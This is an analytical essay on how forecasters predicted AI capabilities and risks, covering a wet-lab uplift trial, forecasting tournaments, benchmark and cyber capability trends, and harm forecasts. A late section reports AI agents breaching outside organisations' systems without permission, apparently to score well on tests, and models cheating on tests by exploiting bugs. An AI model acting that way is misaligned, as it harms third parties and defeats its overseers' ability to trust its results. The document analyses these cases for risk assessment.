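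Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. They estimated that access to language models makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The language models may therefore have lowered the success rate, though the researchers put the chance that they helped at least a little at 85%. Participants with language models also got further before failing, and a larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

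Cautious assumptions can easily compound. An analyst who wanted to be safe might multiply the upper limits on uplift for the three core tasks, each 2.62, and get an 18-fold uplift. The same statistical model puts uplift for the whole core sequence at about 1.3, with an upper limit of 2.35, so the multiplied figure is nearly eight times that limit.

Hong and colleagues' trial was too small to rule out a large effect on the whole sequence. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

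The trial also tested beginners using mid-2025 models. They had four hours of training in how to use a language model, and 40% of those with access never uploaded a photograph to it. The models often got DNA sequences wrong, though newer models make fewer such errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, which makes sense for skills that people learn by watching. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not suit an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk".

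Some features of the design would overstate what a real attacker gains, because the participants had models without the usual safety filters, a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials they needed, and some tasks were simpler than their real equivalents. Other features would understate it, because a real attacker might have training, colleagues, more than eight weeks or a better model. The 1.4 is a reasonable estimate for one kind of person in one summer, but it is neither an upper bound nor a mean for the risk of an attack. Nobody had published a repeat with 2026 models by October 2026.

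### What forecasters expected of the trial

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which runs large studies of expert predictions, asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to forecast the result before they knew it. Parry, Williams and colleagues compared the median forecasts with the outcome in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The last column of the table divides the second figure by the first.

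| | Internet alone | With language models | Implied uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

All three groups overestimated the success rates. Superforecasters came closest and virologists were furthest off, although the groups were small and the differences between them might be due to chance. For uplift, the order was reversed, with virologists closest and superforecasters furthest off. The virologists' implied uplift of 1.3 matches the statistical model's later estimate for the core sequence, perhaps because they expected beginners to do fairly well on their own.

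Even with a small sample, the trial refutes one of these forecasts. If the true success rate with language models were 27%, a group of 77 would produce four or fewer successes about once in a million trials. The 12% forecast for the internet group is harder to reject, because a true rate of 12% would give five or fewer successes about 9% of the time. The two forecasts imply an uplift of 2.3, which is also within the range of 0.74 to 2.62 for a typical task. The forecasters were therefore plainly wrong about how many beginners would succeed with a model's help, but may not have been far wrong about how much the model helped.

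They may also have overestimated for reasons unrelated to dread. Hong and colleagues cite research showing that forecasters on average overestimate treatment effects in social science experiments, where nothing frightening is at stake.

FRI had also asked for the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 or did $1 trillion of damage. The median was 0.3%. After learning the trial's result, 65 of the forecasters answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell by a third, to 0.2%, even though the forecast of beginners' skills had been five times too high. The forecasters evidently thought that most of the danger came from elsewhere, or that a beginner who finished the tasks would still be a long way from causing an epidemic.

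Their other answers fit this reading. If a repeat of the trial found 25% succeeding with models and 5% without, a fivefold uplift, they would put the outbreak risk at 0.7%, a little over twice as high as before. They didn't expect such a result soon. Their median forecast for the group with models was 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. The middle half of the 2026 forecasts lay between 6% and 7.5%, which is narrower than the variation expected from chance. In a group of 77 with a true success rate of 7%, chance alone would move the observed rate by about three points either way.

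### The 2022 tournament

FRI's best-known study is a 2022 tournament in which 169 domain experts and superforecasters predicted threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. The two groups were still far apart on AI at the end. According to Longterm Wiki, a reference site with machine-written summaries, the median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

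The two groups also disagreed about pandemics. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) tabulates their forecasts for a genetically engineered pathogen that kills more than 1% of humanity. The experts put the chance at 1.22% by 2030 and 10.25% by 2100, while the superforecasters put it at 0.25% and 4%. Only 14 of the experts worked on biosecurity, so one or two people with unusually high or low estimates could shift the median noticeably.

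Nobody can score those forecasts yet, but 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have now resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI. On three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, models did much better than either group had thought likely. In July 2025 AI systems also reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which the experts had given an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. On average, the experts had given the four results a probability of 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%.

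On each question, the experts gave the actual outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, multiplying those ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But the same advance in language models led to all four, so they are closer to one piece of evidence, which favours the experts by perhaps 3 to 1.

FRI found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the resolved questions, which covered climate and weapons as well as AI, and their views on any long-run risk. Accuracy on these questions therefore gives little indication of whose extinction estimates to trust. The two groups were about equally accurate. Many questions concerned unlikely events that did not occur, and simply predicting no change was more accurate than the typical forecaster.

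The forecasters expected too much of some other technologies. In 2024, machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air, when the superforecasters had expected 0.32 and the experts 0.60. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, against forecasts of $4.50 and $3.50. The forecasters overestimated heavy equipment and, later, beginners doing laboratory work, but underestimated software. This pattern rests on a handful of cases, but it matters for AI risk because some routes to catastrophe depend on software and others on laboratory work.

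### Epidemics and a test that models had already passed

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters how particular AI capabilities would change the risk of an epidemic. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. Most respondents did not expect AI to reach that level until after 2030, but when the researchers gave OpenAI's o3 model the test, they found that it had already done so by April 2025.

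By the experts' figures, the risk should then have been five times the baseline. But the 77 forecasters whom FRI surveyed about the laboratory trial, some time after August 2025, again gave a median of 0.3% for a similar outbreak in 2028. The two studies had slightly different respondents and definitions. Some forecasters may also have counted on safeguards, since the experts in the earlier study thought that model filters and checks on DNA orders would together remove most of the added risk. Even so, the fivefold rise seems to have disappeared once the test result was real. People may think a high score is more dangerous when they imagine it than when they have seen the model that achieved it.

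The laboratory trial suggests that they were right to drop it. Its participants had o3, the model that had matched the virologists, and still rarely finished the tasks. The experts in the epidemic study underestimated AI capability, but their 1.5% figure probably overstated the risk from a beginner with that capability alone. The trial did not test whether the figure was also too high for a trained attacker. By the rule of three, it would take about 1,000 years without such an epidemic to rule out the 0.3% estimate.

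### Benchmark forecasts since 2025

FRI now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that most of the panel's forecasts were far more modest than the statements by heads of AI laboratories about imminent superintelligence. This gap is weak evidence that the companies exaggerate, because the panel's forecasts have been too low on several measures of capability.

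Late in 2025 the panel forecast the best score an AI model would reach on a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader added that the set held 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. The leading models before it had each solved one, and together they had solved three. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more of 15 about 5% of the time, and the question counted the best of many models, which makes a high score by chance more likely. The experts' forecast was still too low, but this result overstates the error.

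Another panel forecast is harder to excuse. In April and May 2026 the experts predicted the longest software task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours, and their median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Simply projecting the recent pace of one doubling every 4.2 months would have done better. It gives two doublings in the eight and a half months to December, for a record of six hours, while the experts' forecast implied one doubling every seven months.

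Not every group's forecasts were too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviewed 421 forecasts from a survey that reached mainly people who follow AI closely. Half of the respondents expected that by 2030 unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would end extremely badly. Their median forecasts for 2025 did not consistently overstate progress, though critics might suspect this group of alarmism. They were almost exactly right on tests of open-ended machine-learning research and very hard mathematics, too high on a coding test (88%, when the result was 81%) and too low on a hacking test (62%, when the result was 82%).

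The forecasters gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for biological and chemical weapons from medium to high, and it did. Epoch AI concludes that they underestimated uplift. But OpenAI first assigned the high rating as a precaution, so they may only have misjudged how cautious the company would be. They also underestimated the combined revenue of three AI companies, which reached an annual rate of $30.4 billion when they had expected $16 billion. Their only clear overestimate was of public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to call technology the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

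### Faster than the trend in cyber-attacks

AI capability has most clearly exceeded the estimates in cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks the longest hacking task that models can complete with 80% reliability, again measured in expert working time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. In May 2026, AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had substantially exceeded both trends.

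Over a year, a doubling time of eight months means tasks 2.8 times as long, and a doubling time of 4.7 months means tasks 5.9 times as long. A defender who relied on the November figure of eight months would have planned for tasks about half as long as the February figure implied, and growth turned out to be faster than either figure implied.

AISI's figures are cautious in that it limits how much text a model can process on each task. It does this to compare models over time, and says the limit understates what they can do. But the figures rest on limited data. AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks. Six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the newest models solved nearly all of them, so the test can no longer measure how much further those models could go. AISI thinks it is too early to say whether the two models mark a faster trend or a single jump.

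A separate analysis by Lyptus Research, a safety research organisation, had a similar result. It found a doubling time of 9.8 months for models released since 2019 and 5.7 months for those released since 2024, according to Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's Jack Clark. Two models from early 2026 were above both trend lines. One was Anthropic's, so Clark had an interest in the story, but he did not make the measurements. Lyptus also estimated that the best freely downloadable model it tested was 5.7 months behind the leading ones, which limits how long a company's own restrictions can keep attackers from getting an ability.

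AISI's tests don't measure harm. The more realistic ones use simulated networks that nobody is defending, with the attacker already inside. AISI staff state that the results don't show how well the models would do against defended systems.

### Forecasts of harm

The panel's ninth survey, in May and June 2026, asked about harm rather than test scores. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the general public 35%. Experts and superforecasters both thought there was a one in four chance that such an event, if it happened, would happen by 2031. For the experts, this implies a roughly 16% chance of such an event by 2031.

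Superforecasters were slightly more worried than experts about a large accident, although in 2022 they had been far less worried about extinction. They seem to disagree with experts more about the most extreme outcomes than about AI harm in general.

The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity at 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and at 5% and 10% if it is rapid. So anyone who underestimates AI progress will probably underestimate the chance of catastrophe too, even if they judge every other step correctly. Forecasters who doubt rapid progress, and whose forecasts of progress have been too low so far, may need to raise their overall estimates towards the higher figures.

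Only one of the panel's harm forecasts will be checked regularly, the one for losses from cyber-enabled crime. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion of these losses in 2025, up from $10.3 billion in 2022. With slow AI progress, the experts expected $25 billion in 2026 and $46 billion in 2031. With rapid progress, they expected $31 billion and $70 billion. If losses kept doubling every three years, as they did between 2022 and 2025, they would reach about $27 billion in 2026 and more than $80 billion in 2031, which is above even the rapid-progress forecast for that year. Losses may well grow more slowly than they have, and the totals depend on how many victims report a crime, but the 2031 forecast is not inflated by the standard of recent years.

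Other estimates of cyber harm are conditional on a capability becoming widespread. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the AI governance centre GovAI, surveyed a small group of experts about self-spreading programs that destroy data. If AI made the ability to build these programs widely available to attackers, the median estimate of the chance of at least one $10 billion attack in 2026 would roughly triple. Expected yearly damage would rise two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. Repeating the damage figures without that condition presents a hypothetical scenario as a forecast.

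Some catastrophic scenarios are far larger than any recorded incident. Matthew van der Merwe's July 2026 report on attacks on the American power grid, listed on GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page, uses a catastrophic scenario in which about 100 million people lose power for a week. That is about 10,000 times more disruption than any cyber-attack on a grid has caused. If disruption means people multiplied by hours, the worst recorded attack was on the scale of 280,000 people losing power for six hours. Past attacks can't supply a probability for the larger blackout, though the gap doesn't prove it impossible.

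### AI agents in other people's systems

In 2026 several AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out long tasks on their own) entered real computer systems without permission. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. METR later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. Investigators believe the agents were looking for information that would help them score well on the test, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *You Are Not the Target of AI Agents*. Hugging Face found no unauthorised release of software and no damage to its public files.

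At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests. Simmons (2026), in *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say*, reported that the company attributed this to failures in its test environments. By November, Carlson (2026), in *How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents*, had listed agents that reached Australia's Medicare statistics service and a research organisation's private data, and an agent that altered someone else's database.

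Safety researchers had expected something like this. Infosecurity Magazine reports that METR showed in 2025 how models cheat on tests by exploiting bugs, and that telling them not to made a negligible difference. In 2026 the cheating reached outside companies. The cases also bear on Thorstad's objection to arguments about power-seeking AI, which is that an agent might benefit from breaking the rules without being inclined to do it. Here agents did break them, for something as minor as a test score. But access to a company's files is much less than power over people, and the agents were working on hacking tasks or were inside badly configured tests, where such behaviour is most likely.

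On harm, these cases favour the sceptics so far. The known damage is exposed private data, one altered database, and the cost of investigating and cleaning up. The reports describe no deaths, and no losses near the $100 billion in the panel's definition of a major event. The companies say their own test environments failed, which suggests a cheaper remedy than the most worried people would propose, but a company whose agents have just broken into another firm has an obvious reason to blame its test environment.

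Reports of the same event can also make it sound better or worse. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* says that an OpenAI agent "hacked an Australian national healthcare database". In Carlson's account, agents accessed a service that reports Medicare statistics. These appear to be the same incident, but a reader of the first version would probably think patients' records were accessed. ITPro also mentions reports that OpenAI and Anthropic could be investigating tens of thousands of security breaches by their agents. That number may include many trivial cases, and nobody outside the companies can yet say how many were serious.

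If most of those breaches turn out to be real, they will support the warnings about how agents behave more than the warnings about damage. Even so, a record of 20,000 breaches without serious harm would be less reassuring than it seems. By the rule of three, the chance of serious harm could still be as high as about 1 in 6,700 per breach, and at that rate another 20,000 breaches would cause serious harm about three times on average.

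### Whether the same people erred in both directions

No published study scores the same forecasters on both capability and harm. The epidemic study comes closest. Its experts expected AI to reach a high virology score later than it did, and they apparently overestimated how much such a score would raise the risk of an epidemic. Comparing the other studies means comparing different people from similar groups, mainly biosecurity experts and superforecasters whom FRI recruited for separate surveys.

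Superforecasters were the most consistent group, giving the lowest probabilities to AI progress in 2022, the lowest probability of extinction and the lowest success rates in the laboratory trial. This looks more like a habit of expecting little to change than insight into AI. That habit made their forecasts more accurate when beginners struggled with laboratory work, but less accurate when models won gold at mathematics. It would also make their low estimates of catastrophic risk look right in every year without a catastrophe, whatever the true risk is.

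Experts expected more change, so they had the opposite record, doing better on mathematics and worse on the trial. Neither group combined low forecasts of capability with proven overestimates of harm, because nobody has yet been able to prove a forecast of serious harm too high or too low. The overestimate in the trial was of uplift, and a beginner does no harm by completing the tasks. The same forecasters put the chance of a large outbreak at only 0.3%.

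The timing of the evidence could mislead people about the size of the risk. Benchmark forecasts resolve within a year or two and cybercrime forecasts every spring, but forecasts of an epidemic or a war lost to machines may never resolve. For some years, the scored forecasts will therefore mostly show experts underestimating AI capabilities. This would not prove that experts also underestimate the danger, because a model's ability on a test may not translate into practical help. In the laboratory trial, a model that could match virologists on a test gave little help to most of the people using it.
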